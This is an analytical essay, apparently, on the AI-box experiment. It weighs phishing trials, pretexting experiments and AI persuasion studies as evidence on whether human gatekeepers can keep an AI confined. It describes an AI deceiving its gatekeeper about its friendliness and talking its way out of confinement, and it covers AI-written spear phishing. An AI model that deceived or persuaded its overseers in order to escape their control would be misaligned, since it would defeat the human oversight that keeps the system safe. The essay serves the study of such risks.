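# What social engineering, confidence schemes and cult recruitment show about human gatekeepers

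## The AI-box experiment and the claims it was meant to support

The AI-box experiment is a role-play in which one person acts as an artificial intelligence (AI) confined to a sealed computer and tries, by typed conversation alone, to persuade a second person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, first ran it in 2002 and published rules for it that year. The word "gatekeeper" also fits anyone whose refusal keeps something locked, confidential or confined, such as a help-desk worker who will not reset a stranger's password or a nurse who will not give a dose that the hospital forbids.

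Yudkowsky wanted the role-play to show that a human guard is not a secure barrier. On its own it is thin evidence, since it consists of a few private conversations. But people have long talked their way past gatekeepers, and much of what they did is on record. Security staff practise social engineering, which means getting access or information by deceiving or persuading people instead of breaking technology, and some of them count how often it works on their own colleagues. Courts and newspapers have documented swindles, sociologists have followed recruits into closed religious groups, and magicians have passed themselves off as psychics in a laboratory. Most of the people in these cases were in a rather different position from the gatekeepers of 2002, so whether their cases support the role-play's conclusion depends on what exactly the role-play tested.

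### The bet and its rules

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), the mailing-list message that announced the rules, begins with a conversation that Yudkowsky had evidently had many times. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they feel sure that it is safe. The other replies that this might hold a machine less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks both faster and better than people do, would talk the programmers into opening the box. The first speaker cannot see how, because the programmers can always say no. The second offers to test this by playing the AI, and to pay the first ten dollars if the box stays shut.

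The test takes place in a private text channel and lasts at least two hours. Beforehand the gatekeeper may resolve to believe anything at all, as strongly as they like. During the conversation they may refuse for good reasons, bad reasons or none, and may drop out of character to do it. They have only to go on talking until the time is up. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002, for $10 and $20, and both men let him out, as he recounts in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*

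Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the second test. In both tests, the participants had agreed only to secrecy and a minimum time. Yudkowsky reports that he voluntarily followed what later became the AI's side of the rules, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's side earlier. The published protocol is therefore better evidence of what he believed he was testing than of what Russell and McFadzean had agreed to.

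Several of the rules determine which events outside the role-play resemble it. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so it does not count if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing the words of release in answer to another question. Neither does a gift that a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as the blueprint of a manufacturing device or a limited internet connection, unless the gatekeeper then deliberately releases the AI. The gatekeeper must have the right, as well as the physical ability, to open the box. Yudkowsky grants that where security is lax a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but he treats that as a different question.

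The gatekeeper decides alone. They may ask the AI to respond to "advice" from imaginary friends, but they may not consult real ones or make the AI argue before a committee. By default, they play someone who knows the AI project intimately, so they know who is asking and what the other side wants. The AI may promise the gatekeeper's character anything, but the person playing the AI may not pay or threaten the person playing the gatekeeper. The only real stake is a small sum of money due if the AI stays in the box.

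The AI player may lie, however, including about being honest, and decides the results of every test that the gatekeeper runs inside the story. A gatekeeper who asks for a cure for cancer gets one in the story, and one who examines the AI's source code sees whatever the AI player says is there. So the AI can deceive the gatekeeper about whether it is friendly, but the gatekeeper always knows that it is an AI asking to be freed and that typing the phrase frees it.

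Few victims of fraud have been in the gatekeeper's position. An employee who clicks on a link in a forged email does not know that they are giving anyone access. A help-desk worker who resets a password for an impostor knows that they are giving access but is wrong about who is getting it. Neither would count as a release under the protocol. The nearest equivalent outside the experiment would be somebody who knows the rule, recognises the person asking, understands what that person wants, and decides after some hours of talk to give it to them.

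The two releases are limited evidence. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on the protocol page, and secrecy makes them harder to assess. Neither party may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in a message of 9 July 2002 that readers of a transcript would say they would not have fallen for that particular argument, and would go on thinking themselves safe. That is a reasonable concern, but the secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to something that would work on a real guard or to something that works only in a game, such as a wish to see people take the dangers of AI seriously. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he writes that he neither bribed the other player nor used any special trick, but outsiders cannot check this.

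Hal Finney, a reader of the same mailing list, raised a problem that secrecy does not explain. Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, admired the result but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They had said they were firm, but he asked what they thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed a public conversation with each gatekeeper beforehand, in which third parties could ask these questions and offer reasons for refusing, so that a later change of mind would mean more. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to the bottom of the protocol page.

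The exercise is a role-play in the everyday sense, since both parties act a part, but Yudkowsky distinguished role-playing from an experiment. He wrote to the list that both sides in role-playing should have a fair chance of winning, whereas in the experiment it would have been a perfectly good answer if the AI's side had no chance.

### Three claims that the role-play runs together

The opening conversation contains three claims. When the AI's advocate says that humans "are not secure", he means that nobody can rely on a safeguard that depends on a single person's refusal. This reliability claim is about how often a guard gives way, so it can be true even if the guard is not weak-willed. A guard who gives way to one request in a hundred has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of giving way at least once in a hundred independent requests.

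The objector's reply concerns what people know about themselves. An objector may be unable to imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade them once they have made up their mind, a position the protocol page describes as "very strong". The self-prediction claim is that a person's sincere "nothing could persuade me" is weak evidence that nothing would. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* Yudkowsky argues that when people can think of no argument that would convince them, their brains have searched for a path and not yet found one, which does not show that there is none. This reasoning is sound but limited, since a failed search does not show that a path exists either. To find out how reliable such assurances are, one has to see how often people who gave them held out.

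The other position described on the page as "very strong" is that a transhuman could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". A more guarded version, the takeover claim, is that a mind far above human level could persuade a resolved person to release it through text alone. No experiment in 2002 could test this directly, because no such mind existed. The role-play supports it indirectly. A resolved gatekeeper gave way to a human, and a mind far above human level would persuade at least as well, so it could have persuaded the same gatekeeper to release it. Finney's doubt is about whether the gatekeeper was resolved. Even if the argument holds, it covers only the gatekeepers who gave way, and extending it to everyone takes a further step.

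Yudkowsky ties the AI player's rules to the takeover claim and the gatekeeper's rules to the objector's boast. Neither set helps support the reliability claim, since an escape through a trick or a janitor would support it as well as one through a gatekeeper's change of mind. His accounts of the experiment's purpose vary in the same way. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told a sceptic who had asked what the tests would prove that people claim they cannot imagine what could convince them, and that the point is to show them wrong. Later the same day he drew a much broader conclusion. Another correspondent, Colin Hales, had suggested that an AI which understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, and he called all of these moot if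 one can clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in.

Evidence for one of these claims can have no bearing on the other two. Suppose the night janitor lends his phone and the AI gets out. That supports the reliability claim, because the safeguard has failed and anyone who relied on it was mistaken. But the janitor never predicted that he would refuse, so his lapse is not evidence about whether such predictions can be trusted. Nor is it evidence about minds above the human level, since an ordinary person with a plausible story might have got the phone from him.

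A laboratory study provides a much better example for the self-prediction claim. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) investigated whether judges can tell how free people feel to refuse a police search. They brought undergraduates at an American university into a room one at a time. An experimenter, a fellow student in ordinary clothes, asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken outside "to check for some things". The researchers asked another hundred, assigned at random, to imagine the same request and say what they would do. In this second group, 27.6 per cent said that they would hand over the phone, and 14.1 per cent said that a reasonable person would. When students actually faced the request, 97.1 per cent handed over the phone, most of them without hesitation. In a second experiment, the experimenter explicitly told people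 that they were free to refuse, and Sommers and Bohns report that compliance did not fall significantly.

The result has held up in three further studies by the same researchers, which Greco (2024) reports in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*. Compliance reached 94.57 per cent in the results she gives, while people who only imagined the request guessed on average that 43.79 per cent would comply. Even those who had faced the request themselves guessed only 67.30 per cent. One study offered a bonus for an accurate guess, and the guesses were still too low.

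These gaps are large, and they make it hard to trust anyone's account of how they would respond to a request they have never faced. But the students were not acting as guards. They had no rule to keep and had promised nobody anything, and the phone was their own. No individual said "never" and then complied, because the people who predicted and the people who complied were different. The comparison between the two groups still holds, but the studies measure a common misjudgement about social pressure and do not test a considered resolve. They also provide little evidence for the takeover claim, because a student with one scripted sentence is very different from a transhuman persuader.

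*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the takeover claim only. It reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people and some 19,000 typed conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared their subjects and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

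So there is now experimental evidence that a machine can out-argue skilled people in text. The AI's advantage came from producing far more information per minute. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The people it persuaded were also free to change their opinions about policy. They had nothing to guard and had not resolved to hold their position, yet about half of those initially opposed still did not change sides. Hackenburg and colleagues measured relative persuasive skill, which is one part of the takeover claim, but did not test how well a committed person can resist.

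### Questions to put to any case

A single incident seldom bears on all three claims, so it helps to ask the same questions about each incident. The answers largely determine how far the documented record supports the role-play.

- Was there an explicit commitment? That means a rule, promise or stated resolve not to do the thing asked for, known to the gatekeeper beforehand. The students with the phones had none, and Finney doubted how much the commitment of the first two gatekeepers weighed with them.
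- Had anybody forewarned the gatekeeper that someone would try to persuade or deceive them? In the role-play the warning is complete, down to the hour. Workplace warnings are usually general and months old.
- Did the gatekeeper know who was asking? Security people call the false identity or story behind a request a pretext, and the protocol leaves no room for one.
- Did the other side deceive the gatekeeper about facts, or change the gatekeeper's mind about what to do? A clerk who resets a password for a supposed colleague still believes in the rule and thinks that the request satisfies it. A better identity check would have saved the clerk. It would do nothing for a gatekeeper who has all the facts and decides to open the door.
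- Could the gatekeeper consult anyone? Solitude is a rule of the role-play, and a swindler usually has to create it.
- How long did it take? The protocol sets a minimum of two hours, the phone request took seconds, and other approaches run to months or years. A defence that stops a hurried caller may do little against a patient one.
- What was at stake, and for whom? A gatekeeper who loses ten dollars by yielding is in another situation from one who stands to lose a job or a patient.
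- Does anyone know how many attempts failed?

A later game shows how much these details can matter. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch, a pseudonymous software engineer, describes starting out convinced that losing was impossible and typing the release after roughly four hours. Datawitch had stated an intention to refuse, had full warning and knew who was asking, so the game is a fair test of the self-prediction claim. However, no money was at stake, and the person playing the AI was a housemate who knew Datawitch well. Few guards face a persuader who has lived with them, though Datawitch replies that an AI might learn as much from a person's private messages.

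### Base rates and selection on success

Even a long list of cases can mislead if it leaves out the number of failed attempts. The reliability claim is about the base rate, which is the share of all attempts that end with the gatekeeper giving way. But the public usually hears only about incidents that somebody found worth reporting, largely because they succeeded. The bias that results when a record keeps successful attempts and loses failed ones is called selection on success.

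Suppose that impostors make 1,000 calls to help desks and persuade 20 workers to reset a password, a success rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that half of the successes come to light, because money goes missing and somebody investigates, but only one refusal in a thousand does, because a worker who hangs up has nothing to report. The published cases will then include ten successes and about one failure, and a reader who relies on them will think that impostors succeed 91 per cent of the time. If 400 of the 1,000 calls succeed instead, the same reporting rates produce 200 published successes and again about one failure, a rate of over 99 per cent. The published cases therefore make help desks look almost equally vulnerable whether impostors succeed in 2 per cent of calls or 40 per cent. The number of published successes does differ, but it is of no use to a reader who does not know how many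 calls there were.

The role-play's own history shows the same pattern on a small scale. The protocol page lists two tests, both of which ended in release. *Shut up and do the impossible!* mentions three more that Yudkowsky never added to the page. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, and he won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped. The success rate falls from two in two to three in five. By the standard exact calculation, three in five is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. That range assumes the five games were alike, but the later gatekeepers stood to lose far more by yielding. They also seemed to Yudkowsky merely curious, not sincerely convinced that nothing could move them, so their two refusals are hard to count for or against the self-prediction claim.

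Games run by other people add to the number of trials but do not establish how often gatekeepers release the AI. LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, records in its entry on AI boxing that Justin Corwin ran 26 tests with no time limit, using subjects he had approached himself. The entry reports both men's results together, as release on "many - but not all" occasions. In a comment on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a reader who had won as gatekeeper wonders how many others won "predictably" and never thought it worth a post.

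Reporting successes selectively weakens some inferences more than others. One genuine release is enough to disprove the claim that no resolved person would ever open the box, however many refusals went unreported. But even a hundred releases are weak evidence against the claim that this would happen too rarely to matter, unless we know how many attempts were made.

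## Simulated phishing of 19,500 hospital employees

Organisations that test their own staff record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so their figures are not biased towards successes. In a phishing simulation, an organisation sends its employees a forged email like those criminals send, usually with a link to a false login page or harmful software, and counts the employees who respond.

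### The San Diego trial

UC San Diego Health, a university medical centre in California, ran a large simulated phishing trial between January and October 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and administrative staff. In each of eight months, the security team sent every employee one of ten messages, each with a different lure, such as a suspended email account or a shared document. Employees failed if they clicked the link, and the trial did not test whether they would also have entered a password.

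The study mainly tested whether training helps. The security team randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page, while those in the other four groups saw embedded training, a web page saying they had fallen for a simulation and explaining how to spot the next one. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or specific to the message. The team also randomly split each group into four tracks that received the lures in different orders, so that any unusually hard-to-spot message went to both trained and untrained people.

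This precaution mattered because click rates varied widely with the lure. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on either of two messages about a problem with their account or password. Between 9 and 10 per cent clicked on each of three messages about shared documents, 18.6 per cent on a traffic violation notice, and 30.8 per cent on an announcement about holiday policy. In the median campaign, about 10 per cent of recipients failed.

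Most employees resisted any given message, but the share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent after the eighth. About a quarter had clicked at least twice, and one person had failed every simulation. Hundreds of employees clicked on the eighth message after avoiding the first seven.

Training changed these figures very little. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which Ho and colleagues round to 2 per cent in their summary. In a statistical model that adjusted for the lure and earlier failures, a trained employee's risk of failing was 9.5 per cent lower than an untrained employee's. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the 29-point gap between the weakest and strongest lures.

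One reason is that embedded training reaches only the people who click. Another is that few of them read it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail later than those who saw one and did not finish it. But people who choose to finish may be more careful to begin with, and those who finished static pages did no better. Every employee, including those in the control group, also had to take a yearly security course, so the trial measures what embedded training adds to that course. Ho and colleagues found no relation between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked.

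### Other evidence on training

An earlier trial found that training slightly increased clicks on phishing messages. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a large company whose staff ranged from accountants to shop assistants. Over 15 months in 2019 and 2020, the company sent eight simulated messages to each of 14,733 employees. They clicked on 5.67 per cent of the messages, and 32.1 per cent of them clicked at least once. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page after a failure. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, against 3,087 for the other half. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's security staff were protecting them.

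Training in that trial was voluntary in the sense that employees could close the page. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues examined a stricter programme at 20 companies with just over 1,300 employees in total. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter of the year, and they attribute the fall to the training.

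That conclusion is hard to accept because the programme had no untrained control group. The 31 messages' success rates ranged from 0 to 36 per cent, so a few easier-to-spot messages late in the year could have produced some of the decline. Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70 per cent of those who failed once never failed again, but this could happen without any learning. If every employee had a constant 5.1 per cent chance (the year's average) of failing each of ten messages, 78 per cent of those who failed at all would have failed exactly once.

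The two trials with control groups therefore put the effect of embedded training between slightly harmful and slightly helpful. They do not show whether other warnings work better, such as the awareness leaflets researchers have handed out before in-person and telephone tests.

### Why some people click again

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that some people in an organisation are more likely than others to fall for the next phishing message. They studied 17 campaigns at a large American research university between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 staff and 192,840 messages. Recipients clicked on 12.47 per cent of the messages, and in the campaigns that asked for a password or other credentials, 2.99 per cent submitted them. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.04 per cent of the time, compared with 9.25 per cent for people who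 had not.

This pattern can arise even when clicking has no effect on anybody, so it does not establish that clicking is habit-forming or that the training page shown after each click did harm. Suppose that one employee in ten clicks on 40 per cent of phishing messages, that the other nine click on 7 per cent, and that nobody ever changes. In a staff of 1,000, 40 of the 100 susceptible people and 63 of the 900 others will click on a given message. Because susceptible people make up 40 of those 103, 19.8 per cent of the group will click on the next message, compared with 9.2 per cent of the 897 who did not click. The rates in this invented example are very close to the real ones.

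To separate the two explanations, Hydari and colleagues compared several statistical models. In a model that ignores stable differences between people, a click appears to raise the chance of clicking on the next message by 11.6 percentage points. Accounting for those differences, using information such as each person's response to their first message, reduces the increase to 1.4 points. Their preferred model also reweights the records to account for how past clicks affect both later training and later clicks, and it estimates an increase of 7.1 points. They treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the lower and upper limits of the true effect.

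The paper attributes most repeat clicking to stable differences between people rather than to the effect of an earlier click. That conclusion rests on the lower figure, which leaves about an eighth of the apparent effect of an earlier click. At the upper figure, about three-fifths of it remains. Stable differences certainly matter, but how much they matter is less clear than the paper's summary suggests.

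Hydari and colleagues also coded each email for its means of persuasion, such as urgency, authority or an appeal to curiosity. In their preferred model, a past click raised the risk of another by about 4 points when the next message shared none of these with the last one, and by about 11 points when it shared them all. An attacker therefore has some reason to reuse what has already worked on someone.

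### From one message to many

A criminal who writes to a whole organisation usually needs only one person to respond. Let p be the per-attempt rate, the chance that a single message succeeds. Each recipient then resists with probability 1 − p. If the recipients act independently, the probability that all n of them resist is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them yields, which is one form of cumulative rate, is whatever remains:

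1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 3 per cent, close to the share of people who handed over credentials at the American university, and n is 100, the chance that at least one recipient yields is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. With 23 recipients, the attacker is already more likely to succeed than fail. Even if a defence halved the individual rate to 1.5 per cent, the attacker would still have a 78 per cent chance against 100 people. Neither of the controlled trials found training that came close to halving the rate.

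The role-play differs because only the gatekeeper can open the box. An attacker who sends that one person a single message with a 3 per cent chance of success fails 97 times in 100. If the attacker sends the same person 100 messages, the formula again gives a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but this assumes that each message has an independent 3 per cent chance, whoever receives it. The assumption is wrong if some people are more likely to be fooled than others. The table shows three imaginary groups of 100 people, each with an average rate of 3 per cent.

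| Make-up of the group | 100 people, one message each: at least one yields | One person picked at random, one message | One person picked at random, 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody yields to 3% of messages | 95% | 3% | 95% |
| Ten people yield to 21%, ninety to 1% | 96% | 3% | 67% |
| Ten people yield to 30%, ninety never yield | 97% | 3% | 10% |

Differences in susceptibility slightly help an attacker who writes to everyone, because a mass mailing is bound to reach the most susceptible people. But these differences greatly hinder an attacker who must get past one person chosen by somebody else. In the last row, 90 of the 100 possible gatekeepers would never give in, however often the attacker tried. Even a carefully measured average rate does not show which row describes a real workplace.

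Employees in San Diego received about 7.5 messages each and clicked on 12.7 per cent of them. The formula, which assumes that all messages and people are alike, predicts that 64 per cent would click at least once, and 56 per cent did. It predicts 37 per cent for the employees Lain and colleagues studied, of whom 32 per cent clicked, and 41 per cent for those in the study by Tóth and colleagues, of whom 35.5 per cent clicked. The formula overestimates each time, as it should if some people are harder to fool than others, but the differences are modest, so none of these workplaces can have looked much like the last row. With only eight or ten messages per person, though, the trials cannot show whether a small minority would have resisted indefinitely.

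These averages are also hard to apply to a chosen gatekeeper, because the attacker can pick the strongest lure available, or write one for that person, instead of sending an average message.

### Phishing written by AI

Spear phishing is phishing with a message written for one particular recipient. It used to take so much research that attackers reserved it for valuable targets, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do both the research and the writing. Trials on real recipients are still scarce. For example, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 study, had volunteers rate AI-written emails for suspiciousness, citing serious ethical concerns about sending them to the people they were written for.

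The largest trial of personalised phishing emails so far was part of a university's awareness programme. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 people. To personalise an email, their software searched the web for the recipient's email address and read the first five results. Language models then compiled a short profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email, for about three cents. Recipients clicked on 10.0 per cent of these emails, compared with 3.9 per cent of generic ones and 24.2 per cent of those the researchers personalised by hand. Generic emails had similar click rates whether a person or a model wrote them.

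A smaller experiment found far higher click rates, and human experts did no better than AI. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Ordinary scam emails drew clicks from 12 per cent of recipients. The rate was 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, 54 per cent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56 per cent when a person helped the AI.

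The two sets of results are not directly comparable. The volunteers had responded to flyers and emails offering a $5 gift card, told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they had good reason to open a well-aimed message from a stranger. Their groups also averaged only 25 people, which makes the percentages very imprecise. The university trial is a better guide to how employees behave in an ordinary week, although its researchers consider their figure for AI a lower bound because they used freely available models on their own machines and made little attempt to refine the attack.

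AI can also raise click rates without personalisation. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier field study by Weinz and colleagues, with 36,699 recipients in organisations of different sizes. Generic messages written by language models achieved click rates above 30 per cent, particularly in the smaller companies. The holiday policy announcement in San Diego had a similar click rate, which suggests that a well-chosen topic can matter as much as the author.

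The success rate per attempt against a chosen gatekeeper is therefore probably closer to 10 or 25 per cent than to 3. At 24.2 per cent, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 56 per cent of the time. Real attempts on one person are not independent, for the reasons given above, and someone who spots the first forgery may be on guard against the next. Even so, a single employee is a much weaker barrier to a patient attacker than the average results of mass mailings suggest.

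### What kind of failure a click is

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had said beforehand that they would refuse. Employees' training gives them a rule of sorts, which is not to click on suspicious links. But someone who sees nothing suspicious in a message about holiday policy can click without deciding to break that rule, because they do not think it applies.

Clicks are usually explained by inattention, and the best evidence for this comes from a part of the trial by Lain and colleagues that did not involve training. A third of the employees saw a one-line banner above each simulated message warning that it looked suspicious, another third saw a longer banner that listed the reasons, and the rest saw none. People without a banner clicked 3,964 times, those with the one-line banner 1,427 times and those with the longer one 1,289 times. The one-line banner therefore prevented nearly two-thirds of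 the clicks, and adding reasons made no significant difference. Reasons would presumably have helped more if people had weighed up the request and decided to comply, since those who had hardly looked would need only a prompt to look.

This evidence is suggestive, but it does not establish that inattention is the only cause. A banner also gives people new information, that the email software has flagged the message as suspicious. In the same trial, 73 per cent of clicks led to a more dangerous step, such as typing a password into the false website or enabling hidden code in an attachment. Those steps take longer than a click and give people a second chance to notice that something is wrong. Many people evidently still believed the story after they had stopped to deal with it.

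Researchers have seldom asked people for their reasons at the moment of clicking. In a laboratory study, *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) showed 12 people screenshots and recordings of fraudulent messages and asked whether they would respond. One said they would click "without much thought" because the message addressed them by name. Others gave considered reasons, such as having an account with the company named as the sender. Because the study was so small and the situations were imaginary, it can only illustrate that people respond both with and without much thought.

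An employee who clicks on a phishing email has probably mistaken it for a genuine one, and inattention often makes that mistake easier. Whether or not the employee was paying attention, nobody persuaded them to abandon a decision not to click.

The click rates are therefore strong evidence for the reliability claim in the common situation where a safeguard fails if any one of many employees makes a mistake. The evidence is weaker where the safeguard depends on one person, and weaker still where that person knows exactly who is asking and why. The stakes for employees were also low, at least in San Diego, where the hospital had assured staff that their results would not affect their jobs.

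The trials provide almost no evidence on the self-prediction claim, because they did not compare employees' forecasts of their own behaviour with what they later did. Employees who had resisted seven phishing emails could still fall for an eighth, but a record of refusals differs from a sincere statement that one could never be persuaded. As for the takeover claim, the AI systems in these trials sent a single email and could not answer a reply. They did no better than human experts in one trial and much worse than human writers in the other, and the people they were deceiving had made no firm commitment to resist.

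Security researchers offer practical advice that does not depend on the answers to these questions. Ho and colleagues expect technical measures to help an organisation more than training, and mention hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the university trial's researchers work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to contain the damage.

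## Strangers asking university staff for keys and software installs

People can ignore an email without refusing anybody. A visitor or caller can answer objections and keep the conversation going, and refusing them may feel rude. In the 2010s Jan-Willem Bullée, then a doctoral student at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and several colleagues measured how often university staff gave in to strangers' requests made in person or by telephone. Bullée also reported how academics expected they would respond to the same requests, which makes his work unusually useful for the self-prediction claim.

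### Office keys

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees. Each visitor followed a script and asked for the employee's office key. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5 per cent handed it over.

*Physical Location of Smart Key Activators* (Bullée, Montoya Morales and colleagues, 2018) describes the pretext for the request. The building had electronic locks, and the security policy called for employees to walk to a device known as a key activator. The visitor described a problem, offered a solution and asked for the key. Handing it over spared the employee the walk. Employees whose offices were far from an activator were about as likely to agree as those close to one, so the wish to avoid a walk probably explains little of their compliance. Some people gave the visitor more than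 the key requested. "We were often given a whole set of keys", including those to homes and cars, Bullée recalls in the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

Some of the 118 employees, chosen at random, had earlier received a leaflet about social engineering and a discreet reminder of it. Of these, 37.0 per cent gave up their keys, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. The percentages correspond to 17 of 46 warned employees and 45 of 72 unwarned ones, which gives an estimated reduction of between about 8 and 43 percentage points. The warning almost certainly helped, but more than a third of the people who had it still gave a stranger their key. It was also a general warning, and nobody had told them that a particular visitor would try to deceive them.

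Half of the offenders claimed some kind of authority, and this made no significant difference. That is surprising, because social engineers who write about their work often rely on authority. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée and colleagues, 2018) examined 74 successful attacks from four books by social engineers and found that the attackers used authority considerably more often than any other means of persuasion. But the books leave out failed attempts, so they can show only that authority is popular. The experiment was too small to settle the matter. With roughly 59 people in each group, it had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 18 percentage points.

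Later accounts of the key experiment usually give a compliance rate of 59 per cent instead of 62.5 because they use a larger sample. The abstract of Bullée's thesis, in the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017), covers 162 people. Compliance was 58.62 per cent without a warning and 36.96 per cent with one, which fits 68 of 116 people and 17 of 46. The warned group therefore seems unchanged, while the unwarned group has apparently gained 44 people, 23 of whom complied. If so, the extra people were not part of the original random assignment, and 62.5 against 37.0 per cent remains the fairer measure of the warning's effect. The 59 per cent figure is the better estimate of how often an unwarned employee hands over a key.

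### Software over the telephone

The telephone experiment copied a common fraud, in which a caller claims to have found a fault on someone's computer and offers to fix it. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, had four students ring 48 scientific staff in one building on an ordinary Monday. The caller gave a name but no department, and said that the employee's computer was sending out spam. The caller then asked whether the machine had been slow lately, said there was nothing to be ashamed of, and claimed to have helped three other people already that morning. To comply, the employee had to open a website whose address contained the university's name, type in their employee number, and download and run a program, which was in fact harmless.

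Departmental secretaries, who did not know about the experiment, had distributed a warning to some of the research groups one week before the calls and to others two weeks before. It consisted of an emailed leaflet on how telephone fraud works and a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." The results look much more dramatic as percentages than as counts. The last column gives the range of underlying rates compatible with each count, by the standard exact calculation.

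| Group | Installed the software | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, or none remembered | 12 of 26 | 46.15% | 27–67% |
| Warned one week before | 1 of 11 | 9.09% | 0.2–41% |
| Warned two weeks before | 6 of 11 | 54.55% | 23–83% |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that a warning works for a week but has worn off after two. However, one more installation in the one-week group would have doubled its rate to 18 per cent. They report both differences involving that group as statistically significant (p = 0.031 and 0.022), but their test is unreliable with so few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives 0.057 and 0.063, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Even these values are generous, because the researchers assigned the warning to whole research groups, of which there were only nine. If colleagues in a group tend to behave alike, 48 people provide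 less information than 48 unconnected individuals would.

A less obvious weakness is that the researchers relied on employees' memory to decide who had been warned. After each call they asked the employee about the leaflet and the card holder, and anyone who did not remember receiving them counted as a control, even if their department had been sent them. About a third of the staff in the pool were meant to get no warning, which would be 16 people out of 48. The control group had 26, so it may well have included about ten people who had received the leaflet but forgotten it or never opened it.

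Counting people who forgot the leaflet as part of the control group undoes much of the benefit of random assignment, because people who remember a leaflet may be more careful in other ways. Suppose the warning has no effect, and half the staff are attentive and install the software 20 per cent of the time, while the inattentive half install it 60 per cent of the time. The researchers warn 100 people and leave another 100 unwarned, and only the attentive people remember the warning. The warned group then consists of 50 attentive people, 10 of whom install the software. The control group consists of the 100 unwarned people, 40 of whom install it, plus the 50 inattentive people who forgot the warning, 30 of whom install it. The installation rate is therefore 20 per cent in the warned group and 47 per cent in the control group, even though the leaflet had no effect.

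This bias cannot fully explain the real experiment's results, because it should have made the two-week group look good too, and it did not. But with 11 people in each group, chance could easily have hidden the bias in one and exaggerated it in the other. The sorting also makes it harder to attribute the supposed decay to forgetting, the natural explanation, because everyone in the two-week group had told the researchers that they remembered the warning, including the six who installed the software.

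In the thesis's larger telephone sample of 92 people, 40 per cent of those who had not been warned complied, compared with 17.2 per cent of those who had. The 17.2 per cent probably excludes people warned two weeks ahead, because 7 of the 22 warned people (32 per cent) complied in the published experiment. The conclusion that warnings help somewhat does not depend on these numbers, since Koning and Bullée cite a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which training against social engineering had a medium effect that faded slightly with time.

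### What people expected of themselves

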